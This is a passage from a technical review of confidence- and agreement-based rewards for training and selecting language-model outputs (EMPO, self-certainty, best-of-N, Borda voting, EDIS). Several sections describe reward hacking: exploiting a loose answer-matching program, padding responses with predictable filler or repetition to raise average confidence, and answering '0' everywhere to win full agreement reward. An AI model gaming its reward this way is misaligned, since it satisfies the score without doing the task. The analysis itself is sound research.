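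*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also looks for a finer reward. It defines token confidence as the negative average log-probability of the *k* most likely tokens. If *k* were the size of the whole vocabulary, this would equal self-certainty plus a constant. A small *k* leaves out the very unlikely tokens that dominate self-certainty.

### EMPO in practice

Zhang and colleagues sample 7 responses per mathematics question and 12 per question in other fields, including physics and economics. They drop GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model. They also skip any question whose semantic entropy falls outside a set range, though they don't give the range's limits.

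Two examples, each with seven responses, show the purpose of the thresholds. If two responses agree by chance and the other five all differ, the entropy is 1.75 and the matching pair each get an advantage of +1.58. If six agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.41 and that one gets −2.45, even if it alone is correct. Suitable thresholds would exclude both questions. But the filter can't distinguish a correct majority from an incorrect one, because a five-to-two split has the same entropy whether the five are right or wrong.

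The training set for mathematics contained 20,000 questions. The following table compares EMPO with GRPO, which had access to the correct answers. All figures are percentages. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Model | Test | Before training | EMPO | GRPO with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 28.1 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
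| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

The 7B model trained with EMPO leads GRPO in mathematics only because of AMC23, a competition set on which it scored 65.0% against GRPO's 57.5%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that the set has 40 questions and that the EMPO model got three more right. GRPO has a slightly higher average on the other four benchmarks. EMPO seems to have roughly matched training with answers in mathematics, but the 7B model fell 4.4 points short on MMLU-Pro.

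Much of EMPO's gain on MMLU-Pro may have come from learning to follow the test's format. Showing the untrained 7B model five worked examples raised its score to 46.8%, only 3.3 points below its score after EMPO. The untrained 14B model scored 51.4% with the examples, but this was 7.4 points below its score after EMPO.

Agreement rewards also work only if the model's answers already agree to some extent. Zhang and colleagues report that the Qwen base models gave fairly consistent answers before training, whereas the Llama 3 base models were so inconsistent that training failed to converge. With an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model, EMPO raised the mathematics average from 20.8% to 26.3%, close to GRPO's 27.0%.

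### When the grouping is wrong

All these scores depend on the program that decides which answers match. If, among the eight responses in the earlier example, three of the five that agree write "1/2" and the other two write "0.5", a program that compares answers as text will split them, leaving groups of 3, 2, 2 and 1. The entropy then rises from 0.90 to 1.32, and the average share falls from 0.469 to 0.281.

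The advantage of the responses with "1/2" also changes, to +1.13, while that of the responses with "0.5" falls from +0.76 to −0.38, the same as for the two responses that actually give a different answer. Training would therefore favour the notation "1/2". A split can also overturn a majority vote. If four correct responses are split into two clusters of two, three responses that share a wrong answer will win.

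Wrongly *merging* answers lowers the entropy and rewards responses for agreement that doesn't exist. A model can learn to write answers that the program matches with almost anything. Zhang and colleagues first tried grouping free-form answers with DeBERTa, and they blame its poor grouping for the frequent reward hacking that followed.

Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Those answers were mostly short and factual, while Zhang and colleagues' data included matrices and code. Zhang and colleagues also used the groupings for training rather than error detection, where a grouping mistake affects one estimate. In training, a mistake that raises the reward makes similar answers more common.

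EMPO's final version uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to verify answers. The text describes a two-way test, but the printed code runs the test in only one direction, presenting one answer as the correct solution and the other as a student's attempt. The code also compares each new answer with only one member of each group, which saves time but is based on the assumption that matching is transitive. If the verifier accepts a difference of 1, then 100 matches 101 and 101 matches 102, but 100 doesn't match 102, so the grouping depends on which answer comes first.

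Even a strict two-way entailment test can group answers wrongly for a particular question. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave only the year, 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate clusters and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the samples didn't conflict.

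### Long text and code

He and colleagues point out that agreement rewards need a way to extract an answer and a rule for comparing answers, which many general tasks lack. EMPO's data reflects this limit, because Zhang and colleagues removed every question containing "prove" or "proof" and kept only those with reference answers under 129 characters. The "free-form" results are therefore for short answers. Selecting the questions relied on reference answers, even though the reward didn't.

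Longer passages often agree only in part, so Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy across a claim's questions predicted false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was true. A reward built this way would require many extra model calls per response and would probably favour responses that make few claims or very safe ones.

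Jin and colleagues note that equivalent programs can look very different and that checking them usually requires running them. One could run two programs on the same inputs and group them if the outputs match. This requires suitable inputs and a safe place to run the code, and programs that agree on the tested inputs may still differ on others. Jin and colleagues tested only rewards computed from token probabilities, so their experiments don't show how well agreement would work for code.

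### Errors that the samples share

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Their method doesn't help when a model has learned a misconception and repeats it every time. An error detector would miss the misconception, but an agreement reward would give it the highest possible score. Yang and colleagues note that feedback generally becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence, and samples from one model are far from independent evidence.

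When a model's most likely answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes that answer more likely to win a majority vote. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.4, the wrong answer wins a vote of seven about 71% of the time and a vote of 64 about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that some label errors generally can't be identified or corrected without external supervision.

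*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training makes this worse, because a popular wrong answer earns rewards and its share of the vote grows from round to round. The paper proposes verifying answers with an external tool, which can break the cycle but means the reward is no longer purely intrinsic.

### Protection from token-level shortcuts

The best argument for agreement rewards is that they ignore how a response is written. The shortcuts that raise token-level scores, such as adding predictable text or making very unlikely tokens even less likely, don't change which answer group a response belongs to. Zuo and colleagues claim that majority voting mitigates reward hacking, which is reasonable for these shortcuts.

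The reward depends only on the final answer. A careful derivation and a guess earn the same reward if they reach the same result, so the model has no direct incentive to reason well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could settle on its most frequent answers without careful reasoning, and they added the entropy filter partly for this reason. A model that answered "0" to every question would have a semantic entropy of zero and earn the full reward from both EMPO and TTRL.

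## How length and repetition change each score

Unlike agreement rewards, token-level scores depend on the whole text, so they can change when a response gets longer or repeats itself, even if the answer stays the same. This happens even before any training changes the model.

### A hundred predictable tokens

For example, a 100-token response might have an average log-probability of −0.30, an average token entropy of 0.30 and a self-certainty of 17. Appending 100 tokens of filler, such as a restatement of the question, each with a probability of 0.99, adds only about −1.0 to the sum of log-probabilities, because the logarithm of 0.99 is about −0.01. Each filler position has an entropy of 0.056 and a self-certainty of 20, assuming one alternative token has the remaining 0.01 probability.

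| Score | Original | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −30.0 | −31.0 |
| Response probability | 9.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Average log-probability | −0.30 | −0.155 |
| Summed token entropy | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Average token entropy | 0.30 | 0.178 |
| Average self-certainty | 17.0 | 18.5 |

The response probability falls by a factor of about 2.7, but all three averages show more confidence. Without filler, the model would have to raise the typical probability of the original tokens from 0.74 to 0.86 to get the same average log-probability.

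An average rises whenever the added tokens score better than the existing average. Here, any filler token with a probability above 0.74 (*e*<sup>−0.30</sup>) would raise it. Padding therefore helps uncertain responses most, and the same filler would slightly lower the score of a response that already averaged −0.005.

Over a hundred such positions, summed entropy gets worse by 5.6, while summed log-probability gets worse by only 1.0. The log-probability figure assumes that the sampler drew the likely token all hundred times, which has a 37% chance. Averaged over all possible draws, summed log-probability also gets worse by 5.6, which follows from the chain rule.

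A *sum* of self-certainty would have the opposite bias, toward longer outputs. Self-certainty is never negative, so every extra token would raise the total, however uncertain the model was about it. Dividing by length removes this bias, but the model could still raise its score by adding predictable filler.

Filler with a high top probability doesn't always raise self-certainty, though. With the Llama vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a position with probability 0.99 on one token and the rest spread evenly has a self-certainty of 4.6. A position split evenly between two synonyms, with only 0.0001 spread evenly over the other tokens, has a self-certainty of 9.2. Adding filler positions like the first to a text made of positions like the second would raise average log-probability and lower average entropy, which both count as higher confidence, but it would also lower self-certainty. Whether padding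 raises self-certainty therefore depends on how the model distributes probability among the tokens it doesn't write.

### When the likeliest output is empty

Summed log-probability is strongly biased toward short text. A 20-token guess that averages −1.0 per token has a sum of −20, so it is about 22,000 times as likely as the 100-token response above, even though its typical token has a probability of 0.37. Length can easily outweigh confidence among longer responses too. If a 300-token response averages −0.10 per token, adding 60 more such tokens lowers the sum by 6, about as much as making each of the original tokens 2% less likely.

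Machine translation provides an extreme example. Translation programs usually look for the most likely output with *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of high-scoring partial translations at each step and can miss the most likely one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search algorithm that always finds it. A translation's summed log-probability can only fall as the translation grows, so the algorithm can abandon a partial translation once its score drops below that of the best complete translation found so far.

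In a test on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German, an exact search found that the model's most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of them. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3 and never returned an empty translation. The most likely translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Even with a larger, heavily tuned model, it was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

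The most likely output can still be very improbable. Suppose a translation model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position, so an empty translation has a log-probability of −6.9. A good 20-token translation that averages −0.4 per token has a total of −8.0, so the empty one scores higher. Ordinary sampling would produce the empty translation only about once in a thousand attempts, so a bias like this can go unnoticed until a method searches for high-scoring outputs.

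Stahlberg and Byrne also tried dividing the score by length, on a subset of about half the sentences. This lengthened the exact search's translations from 74% to 103% of the reference length and raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4. Plain beam search reached 37.0 on the same sentences, so they conclude that normalization corrects the length but not the model's underlying error. But the remaining gap is only 0.6 points, so most of the BLEU loss on these sentences came from length.

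### Why repeated text becomes predictable

If all candidates have the same length, sums and averages rank them identically and none can stop early. The highest-scoring text then tends to be repetitive. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), GPT-2 Large continued a news story about unicorns. Beam search with 32 candidates got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. A more thorough search, with 64 or more candidates, stopped right after the prompt.

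Holtzman and colleagues also found that token probabilities stay high in repetitive beam-search text but keep rising and falling in human writing, because people regularly write words that are hard to predict. When they fed the model repeated phrases, the probability of the phrase increased with each copy for the vast majority of phrases tested, including randomly generated ones.

The likely mechanism is copying. After "I love oranges. I love", repeating "oranges" is a good guess because it followed "I love" earlier in the text. Each new copy adds another example of the pattern. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this in a model with 750 million parameters by repeating each sentence 100 times. It used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 made of random tokens.

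After a single repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more likely than before, even in the random strings. Their probabilities kept rising with further repetition until they leveled off. They rose faster for sentences that started out more likely, so loops form most easily in text that already scores well.

People rarely repeat whole sentences back to back. Xu and colleagues found a rate of 0.02% in their Wikipedia text, so it is odd that a model trained on that text would do so. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the problem to repetition in the training data, and greatly reduced it by dropping attention to repeated words during training. The two findings are compatible if models learn to copy from useful repetition, such as names and set phrases, and then copy whole sentences too. The problem persists in newer systems. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes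 loops in small models that transcribe documents, in which each repeated token raises the probability of the next repetition.

Repetition changes a score more than ordinary filler does, because repeated text becomes easier to predict. For example, the tokens in a 20-token sentence might each have a probability of 0.5 the first time the sentence appears, 0.8 the second, 0.95 the third and 0.99 after that.

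| Copies of the sentence | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.9 | −0.69 |
| 2 | −18.3 | −0.46 |
| 3 | −19.4 | −0.32 |
| 10 | −20.8 | −0.10 |

The fourth through tenth copies together lower the sum by only 1.4. So although repetition never raises the sum, it barely lowers it once a loop is under way. The average, by contrast, improves with every copy.

### Length in naturally sampled responses

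These calculations show how a score can change, but not how often it does in the text that models normally write. Kang and colleagues plotted each confidence measure against response length for LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics questions released after the model they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew 64 responses per question and measured length in characters. Longer responses had higher confidence on every measure except self-certainty, which stayed roughly level.

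On difficult MATH questions, self-certainty also gave low scores to the unanswered responses that perplexity favours. Kang and colleagues say that these responses often repeat themselves, stop early, or go on for so long that they ignore the formatting instructions. Perplexity's preference for the repetitive responses fits the arithmetic above, but its preference for those that stop early needs another explanation, because length normalization removes the advantage of short text. It is also unclear why self-certainty scores these responses low. The model may give the next word of a loop a high probability but spread the remaining probability widely over other words, as in the example with a self-certainty of 4.6.

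Kang and colleagues conclude from the level plot that a model can't manipulate self-certainty by writing longer but meaningless reasoning. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which shares three authors with their paper, repeats the point about length as a reason to train on self-certainty. The paper also says the reward should encourage more detailed reasoning, so by its own account longer responses can score higher.

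The conclusion doesn't follow from the plot. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 990 are ordinary, with an average length of 500 tokens (standard deviation 150) and an average self-certainty of 17 (standard deviation 0.5). Length and score are unrelated among these. The other ten are padded to 1,000 tokens and have a self-certainty of 19. The correlation between length and score across all 1,000 is only 0.12, so a scatter plot would show no obvious trend. Yet a random group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing a padded response, which would usually have the highest score in the group.

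A correlation between length and score describes typical responses, while selection and training pick out the highest-scoring ones. Natural samples may contain almost no padding of this sort, which would bring the correlation closer to zero without showing how a padded response would score. The plot also pools responses from different questions. If harder questions produce longer and less confident responses, this could cancel a tendency for longer responses to the *same* question to score higher.

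One could test the claim directly by appending restatements, repeated sentences and polite closing remarks to finished responses and comparing the scores before and after. This would take little compute, since the model only has to run over the new text once. If self-certainty rose for even one kind of filler, the claim would be false, regardless of the scatter plot.

### Long reasoning traces

Kang and colleagues' Llama model wrote fairly short solutions, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and their longer responses are usually worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found more errors in longer responses across six mathematics benchmarks, even among responses that finished well before the length limit. The pattern was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained on worked examples.

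Length alone can predict correctness very well when it tracks the difficulty of the question. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs for length between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models, with the highest from a model that had no reasoning training. The paper also cites an earlier finding that length correlates above 0.8 with the number of high-entropy tokens, so counting words like "wait" may mostly be an indirect measure of length.

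Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared length and confidence for eight variants of reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. For each combination they sorted the responses into five groups by score and correlated the score with accuracy across the groups. These are the averages over all 32 combinations:

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
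|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | 0.594 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Negative token entropy | 0.571 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |

Self-certainty was the best of the confidence measures, but on average it did only slightly better than counting tokens. On the science questions, its correlation was 0.996 for one model and −0.532 for another. Each correlation uses only five points, and the method is sensitive to more than how a measure ranks responses, since log-probability and negative perplexity always rank them identically but their averages differ by 0.3.

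*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* offers a cleaner comparison because it ranks each response only against others to the same problem. It used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to write 16 responses to each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. It defines token confidence as the average of −log *p* over the 20 most likely tokens.

The study's main score, taken from the DeepConf method, is the lowest average token confidence in any sliding window of 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.585, compared with 0.715 for preferring the shorter response. On GSM8K, the two were nearly equal, at 0.625 and 0.636.

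To find out what the score adds to length, the study subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of length, fitted a line predicting one from the other, and ranked responses by the residuals. The AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than chance. The same happened with average confidence over the whole response. These results come from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare, so the study could have missed a modest effect on that dataset.

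The study partly replicates the level plot. Among correct MATH-500 responses, average confidence had almost no relationship with length (rank correlation −0.08), but on GSM8K it clearly fell as responses got longer (−0.50). Kang and colleagues had found the opposite for the other measures. A length bias therefore depends partly on what a model adds when it writes more. Llama's extra text may have been routine elaboration, while a reasoning model often reconsiders earlier steps in its extra text.

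Some direct evidence supports this. In the reasoning model's traces, confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" (by about 1.3 standard deviations on MATH-500) and took about 50 tokens to recover. Incorrect responses contained slightly more of these words than correct ones, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8. Padding can still distort an average, because filler adds length without the difficulty that makes natural traces long.

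### Other ways to combine token scores

The most common remedy for the bias toward short text is to replace the product of the token probabilities with their *geometric mean*, which is *e* raised to the average log-probability. He and colleagues suggest using this mean, or the average log-probability itself, to correct the short responses they observed when training on response probability. They didn't test this separately, but their trajectory-level entropy reward already uses the average log-probability, and they blame averaging for the repetitive text that reward produced in training. Using the geometric mean would probably replace the bias toward short text with a bias toward repetitive text.

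A worst-window score like DeepConf's avoids part of this problem because appending text adds windows without changing the old ones, so the minimum can't rise. To see the limits, suppose the first 50 tokens of the original response average −0.20 and the last 50 average −0.40. The model can put the filler at the end or write one filler token after each original token. Assume the original tokens keep their probabilities in both cases.

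| Way of combining log-probabilities | Original | Filler at the end | Filler after each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −30.0 | −31.0 | −31.0 |
| Average | −0.30 | −0.155 | −0.155 |
| Lowest average over 50 consecutive tokens | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.205 |
| Average over the last 50 tokens | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.205 |

Filler at the end of a response has little effect on the worst-window score, but filler mixed into the difficult passage can raise it. If the response is shorter than the window, the score is just the average over the whole response, so filler anywhere can raise it. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, 44% of the answered MATH-500 responses and 75% of the answered GSM8K responses were shorter than the window. Scoring only the last part of the response is the easiest method to exploit, because a predictable ending then determines the whole score.

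Taking a minimum also brings back the bias toward short responses, because a longer response has more windows and so more chances for one of them to be unusually low. Token confidence drifts slowly, so entire windows can be high or low. If it varied independently from one position to the next, averaging over 2,048 tokens would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of about 45, and the extra windows would hardly matter.

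The researchers checked this by tracking individual MATH-500 responses as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. The worst-window score fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 when they shuffled the same tokens' confidence values to remove the slow drift. Growing longer therefore lowers the score even when nothing goes wrong in the reasoning.

An average that gives recent tokens more weight, with a time constant of 256 tokens, raised the AUROC on MATH-500 from 0.585 to 0.684, but no shorter or differently weighted window beat the original on GSM8K. Rapid fluctuation from one token to the next was more common in incorrect responses. It kept a little of its predictive value after the correction for length, with AUROCs of about 0.55, but combining it with length didn't improve on length alone.

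Another approach leaves the score unchanged and compares only responses of similar length. This prevents either bias from deciding the ranking, but groups of eight or sixteen may contain few close matches. Fitting a line, as the study did, uses every response but assumes that the score changes linearly with the logarithm of length. Both methods can also discard useful information. If a response is long because the model's reasoning went wrong, its length is evidence of error, and the score can no longer reflect that evidence once the effect of length is removed.

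Controlling for length doesn't remove the incentive to write predictable text. Of two 500-token responses, one may use all its tokens for a proof, while the other uses half for a proof and half to restate the question. The second will usually have the higher average confidence per token, because restated text is easy to predict.

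## Ranking samples in best-of-N selection

A confidence score's bias toward long or repetitive text affects selection only when one of the samples is unusually long or repetitive. Otherwise, selection depends on how well the score ranks ordinary responses to the same question, which best-of-N experiments test directly. In the most detailed comparison, by Kang and colleagues, self-certainty performed best among the confidence scores at large N but clearly worse than a majority vote.

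### Confidence scores on the same samples

Kang and colleagues compared the scores on LiveBench-Math using their usual set-up, in which each score selects from 4 to 64 Llama responses per question. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged the accuracies.

Every response from which a program couldn't extract an answer was removed before selection. This probably improved selection by perplexity, which tends to favour such responses. The baseline takes the first response with a usable answer.

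From N = 16 upward, scores that use the whole next-token distribution generally beat perplexity. Only self-certainty kept improving up to N = 64, while the others levelled off or declined after 16. Its improvement was small, from 20.87% at N = 8 to 22.01% at N = 32, compared with 17.66% for the first usable answer. These results cover only one model and one dataset. On the other test sets, the main comparison is between self-certainty and voting, which doesn't show whether entropy or perplexity would have done worse there too.

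### Self-certainty against majority voting

Choosing the most frequent answer, which many papers call *self-consistency*, beat self-certainty on every test set with answers that a program can compare. The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows results for a combination of the two methods, explained below.

| Test set | N | First usable answer | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Borda vote, *p* = 1.2 |
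|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 64 | 42.93 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.85 |
| MATH level 3, reasoning model | 64 | 81.43 | 84.08 | 87.62 | 88.06 |

The last row comes from a single trial with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long reasoning traces. The other rows use the same Llama model as before.

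Self-certainty carries some information about correctness. On MATH, it adds 7.6 points over taking the first usable answer, while a score with no such information would add almost nothing at any N. The gain is about half of what voting adds. Voting also benefits more from extra samples, rising by 4.8 points between N = 8 and N = 64, compared with 2.1 for self-certainty. This makes sense because a score computed from one response contains no information about whether the other responses agree with it.

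### Borda voting

Kang and colleagues combine the two signals by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the response at rank *r* a number of votes that depends on its rank:

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

The answer with the most votes wins. The method adapts the Borda count, an election system that gives candidates points based on their place in each ranking. At *p* = 0 every response gets one vote, so the method is ordinary majority voting. As *p* grows, the result depends more and more on the top-ranked response alone.

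Suppose five responses to "7 + 5 =" have these ranks and answers:

| Rank by self-certainty | Answer | Votes, *p* = 0 | Votes, *p* = 1 | Votes, *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for 12 | | 2 | 7 | 29 |
| Total for 13 | | 3 | 8 | 26 |

The wrong answer wins at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and the right one wins at *p* = 2. With few responses, even a moderate *p* can give the top response more votes than all the others combined. At N = 4 and *p* = 2, it has 16 votes and the other three have 14 between them, so Borda voting always agrees with self-certainty alone. The reasoning model's results confirm this, as both methods score 83.29% at N = 4.

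Borda voting is only slightly more accurate than majority voting. On MATH, it gains 0.7 points at *p* = 1.2. The reasoning model gains 0.44 points, which would be five problems if its test set has 1,131, a size consistent with its scores. The choice of *p* affects accuracy by more than these gains. On MATH at N = 64, accuracy falls to 60.02% at *p* = 2, well below majority voting. Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 responses and 1.2 for 32 or more, but they chose these values by looking at test results. They say that searching over *p* works best, which requires labeled questions.

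They also tried adding up the self-certainty of all responses with the same answer, which scored 63.51% on MATH at N = 64. This is almost the same as the plain vote because self-certainty values are typically so close together that each response gets nearly equal weight. For example, the weights of the two solutions to the question about sixteen glasses would differ by only 4%.

Choosing the answer with the highest *average* self-certainty was far less accurate on MATH than using a single response, with accuracy of 46.92% at N = 8 and 32.94% at N = 64. An answer shared by 40 responses has an average close to the typical score, so an answer that occurs only once can beat it with one unusually high score. Drawing more samples produces more of these one-off answers. Plain best-of-N is less vulnerable because a common answer appears in many responses, any of which could have the top score.

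### Writing code

Voting doesn't apply directly to code generation, because a majority vote over 64 different programs is no better than picking one at random. In *universal self-consistency* (USC), the model is instead given all the responses and selects the one most consistent with the others.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Kang and colleagues found that USC did worse than greedy decoding with the 8B Llama model but better with Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both models. It also beat USC and improved as N grew. Tasks like these suit a token-level score best, because it needs no rule for comparing answers. The comparison doesn't include running the programs and grouping them by output, which would be a stronger baseline than USC.

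Kang and colleagues also plotted an *oracle*, which always picks a correct response if the sample contains one. It did far better than self-certainty and Borda voting on all five datasets, so the model often wrote a correct response that neither method selected.

### Why more samples can hurt

More samples make it more likely that at least one response is correct. They also make it more likely that a wrong response has an exceptionally high score. Which effect wins depends on the top end of the score's range, as this made-up example shows:

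| Score | Share of responses | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2% | 0% |
| High | 30% | 80% |
| Low | 68% | 40% |

Overall, 51% of the responses are correct. The score is reasonably informative, since a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one 64% of the time (counting ties as half). Best-of-N picks a response with a very high score if the sample contains one, otherwise one with a high score, and one with a low score only if there are no others.

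| N | Chance of picking a very high score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 4 | 8% | 65% |
| 8 | 15% | 66% |
| 16 | 28% | 58% |
| 64 | 73% | 22% |

Accuracy rises until about N = 8 and then falls, although the model and the score stay the same. The 2% of confident errors barely affect the score's average performance, but they determine how it performs at large N. A milder form of this effect may explain why accuracy with the other scores stopped improving after N = 16 in the LiveBench-Math comparison. Accuracy with self-certainty kept rising up to N = 64, but it could still decline at larger N.

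### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-N can change what a user sees only by so much, because every candidate is a sample from the original model. To calculate the limit, rank all possible responses by score and give each a percentile *u* between 0 and 1. The percentile of an ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. For the best of N samples, the density at *u* is *Nu*<sup>N−1</sup>, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence from the original distribution is the average logarithm of this density:

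$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step holds because log *u* averages −1/N for the best of N samples. The divergence is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.8 at N = 16 and 3.2 at N = 64.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the sample almost never contains duplicates. That holds for long reasoning traces but usually not for their final answers, so the distribution of answers may shift by much less than 3.2 nats.

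Selecting from N samples can make any given response at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model writes a particular degenerate text once in a million responses, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee good output. In the invented example, accuracy drops to 22% while the divergence stays within the 3.2-nat limit. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) also found large differences in response length that estimates of the divergence didn't reflect.

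They calculate that the selected response scores higher than a fresh sample with probability N/(N + 1), or 98.5% at N = 64. No other way of favouring high scores raises this probability by more than one percentage point at the same divergence. Best-of-64 therefore raises self-certainty about as efficiently as possible, yet it raised accuracy on MATH only from 49.1% to 56.7%. The main limit on the gain is how well self-certainty predicts correctness.

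### Selecting one step at a time

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) applies self-certainty while the model is still writing its response. The model writes 2, 4 or 8 candidates for the next reasoning step, keeps the one with the highest average self-certainty, and repeats this for up to 40 steps. A step usually ends at a blank line.

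The tests covered Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on MATH-500 and 100 GSM8K questions. The method beat greedy decoding and, in several cases, matched or beat majority voting with the same number of samples. But majority voting with two samples is a weak baseline, because the two responses either agree or tie, and with random tie-breaking the vote is exactly as accurate as a single response.

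A follow-up with the 3B Qwen model on 100 MATH-500 questions used 16 candidates per step. Accuracy peaked when selection was limited to the first one to five steps, and fell when it covered all of them. Legrand and colleagues suspect overoptimization, where repeated selection for confidence eventually favours brittle or degenerate reasoning.

The divergence bound makes this plausible. Choosing among 16 candidates adds at most 1.8 nats per step, so the bound is 5.5 nats after three steps and 73 after forty, compared with 3.2 for choosing once among 64 complete responses. The evidence for the decline is still tentative, since it comes from one small model and 100 questions.

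### Counting spikes in entropy

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, argue that an average discards useful information about how entropy changes over a response. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score counts two kinds of spike. A *burst* is a position where entropy rises by more than a threshold within a fixed number of tokens. A *rebound* is a position where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a threshold. If *S* is the average of the two counts and *H* is the sequence of token entropies, then

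$$\mathrm{EDIS} = S \cdot (1 + \mathrm{Var}(H))$$

Lower values indicate steadier reasoning. The rebound count is close to a plain count of high-entropy tokens. About half the tokens in a typical reasoning trace have almost no entropy, so the lowest earlier value soon drops to near zero. After that, every token with entropy above the threshold (1.33 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments) counts as a rebound. The count also isn't divided by length, so longer responses tend to have worse scores. They don't report a comparison between EDIS and a simple preference for short responses, so it is unclear how much the spikes add.

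One paper used EDIS, self-certainty and average entropy to weight votes among responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four mathematics test sets. With the largest pool of responses, accuracy was 60.6% with EDIS, 51.7% with self-certainty, 50.9% with average entropy and 46.2% with an unweighted vote. The paper describes this pool as 16 candidates, but it was probably 16 batches of eight, or 128 responses, because even with a pool of "one" the vote beats the average response by 12 points, which is impossible with a single response.

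The weighting also favours EDIS. A response's self-certainty score is its number of votes, so responses with typical scores get nearly equal votes. With EDIS, each response's weight is 1/(EDIS + 0.1). The paper's example responses score 7.9 and 110.8, so the steadier one, at 7.9, gets about 14 times as many votes. A fair test would give both measures the same spread, for instance by using ranks.

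The results also depend on temperature. With the largest pool, self-certainty beat entropy by 9.6 points at temperature 0.6 and lost to it by 10 points at temperature 1. On the small AMC23 set, EDIS averaged 55.8%, below self-certainty, entropy and the plain vote.

Zhu and colleagues report that EDIS also improved reinforcement learning, but they used it only to filter or weight responses already marked against an answer key, not as the reward.

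### Spreading out the votes

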